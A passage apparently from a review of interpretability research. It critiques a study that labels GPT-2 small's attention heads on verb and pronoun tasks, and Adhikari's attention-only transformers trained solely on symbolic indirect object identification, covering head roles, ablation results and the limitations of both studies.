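| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% | 74% |
| All combined | 125 | 80% | 100% | 60% |

The circuits for plurals and negation do little better than guessing, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how the model handles either. The largest circuit contains most of the model's heads. Africa warns that his search may miss heads that matter only in combination, and he left out MLPs.

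He gave the 12 heads four labels, which he says he applied "very loosely". Heads 0.8 and 1.0 spread their attention over the earlier words, 1.1 attends to "and", and 0.4 and 6.0 attend mostly to their own position or evenly to everything. The main label is for heads that attend from the verb to the subject.

These labels come from attention patterns on complete sentences such as "Alice walks". But when the model has to choose the verb, the last token is "Alice", so the main label describes attention from a position that doesn't exist during the task. On the simplest prompts, the model doesn't need to move information from an earlier word, because the subject is the last token and MLPs can process it there. Africa also notes that many late heads attend to the first token whatever the grammar, so they may have nothing to do with verbs.

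The result fits the idea that heads get loose labels when the task involves looking up a property, but it tests that idea poorly. Africa had an 80-hour limit, so the pronoun and verb studies were both short projects, and lack of time explains the loose labels just as well as the task does. A better test would apply the acronym study's separate contrast prompts and whole-circuit evaluation to "Alice and Bob", where the model has to use earlier words, and would include the MLPs.

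The attention patterns are still somewhat useful for understanding the pronoun circuit. Head 0.4 attends to its own token in both studies. On pronoun prompts, head 6.0 attends from "is" to the name just before it, but Africa did not find a strong preference for "Alice" when the head attends from "walks". This is slight evidence that 6.0 is more than a previous-token head.

### IOI in models trained on nothing else

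GPT-2 small was trained on general text, so its circuits can't show which of their features the task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari removed the influence of general text by training tiny models only on a symbolic form of IOI. Each prompt has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker where the model must give the name that appeared once. With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible prompts.

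| Model (no MLPs) | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer, one head | Gives each of the two names a probability of about 50% |
| One layer, two heads | Always right |
| One layer, two heads, no position embeddings | About 70% right |
| Two layers, one head in each | Comparable to the model with two heads in one layer |

In the successful one-layer model, one head attends to the first two names and raises the logits of both. The other head mainly raises the logit of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one. As an invented example, suppose the answer is "Mary". If the first head adds 1 to the logits of "Mary" and "John", and the second adds 1 to "Mary" and subtracts 1 from "John", the totals are 2 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". The second head's output also partly raises both names, so the two roles are not fully separate.

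Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the repeated name's last occurrence and to the name that occurred once. But in a one-layer model, a name's attention score depends only on that name and its position, so the third name cannot change which of the first two gets more attention. The reported preference for the name that occurred once probably comes from averaging over prompts with different names. The head could still solve the task by subtracting the name in the third position.

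These two heads have different roles although the model never saw general text, so training on the task alone can produce mixed roles. When Adhikari trained the same architecture without position embeddings, the heads looked more uniform, with both attending mostly to the correct name, but the model was right less often. So whether heads divide a job can depend on what information they have, even when the task and the number of heads stay the same.

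In the two-layer model, the second head depends on the first. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the first layer's output was removed from the second head's queries, by 93% when it was removed from the values and by 27% when it was removed from the keys. (Adhikari's abstract describes the link as mainly between queries and keys, but these figures point to queries and values.) The same task can therefore be solved in one step or two. The number of transfers depends on the circuit a model has learned, and the task sets only a lower limit.

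The comparison with GPT-2 small is also limited because Adhikari's models were trained on every possible prompt, all of the same length and using only six names, while GPT-2 small has to handle many names in varied sentences. Some of the 26 heads in its circuit may be needed for that variety. Others may be there because they serve different tasks, the explanation Adhikari favours.

Two-head models can't show which of these possibilities is right, because they have no spare heads that could become backups or work against the answer. Training a model with a dozen heads on symbolic IOI alone would be more informative. If some heads became backup or negative name movers, general text would not be necessary to produce them. If none did, the next step would be to add more names and sentence forms, and then ordinary text, to see which change produces them.
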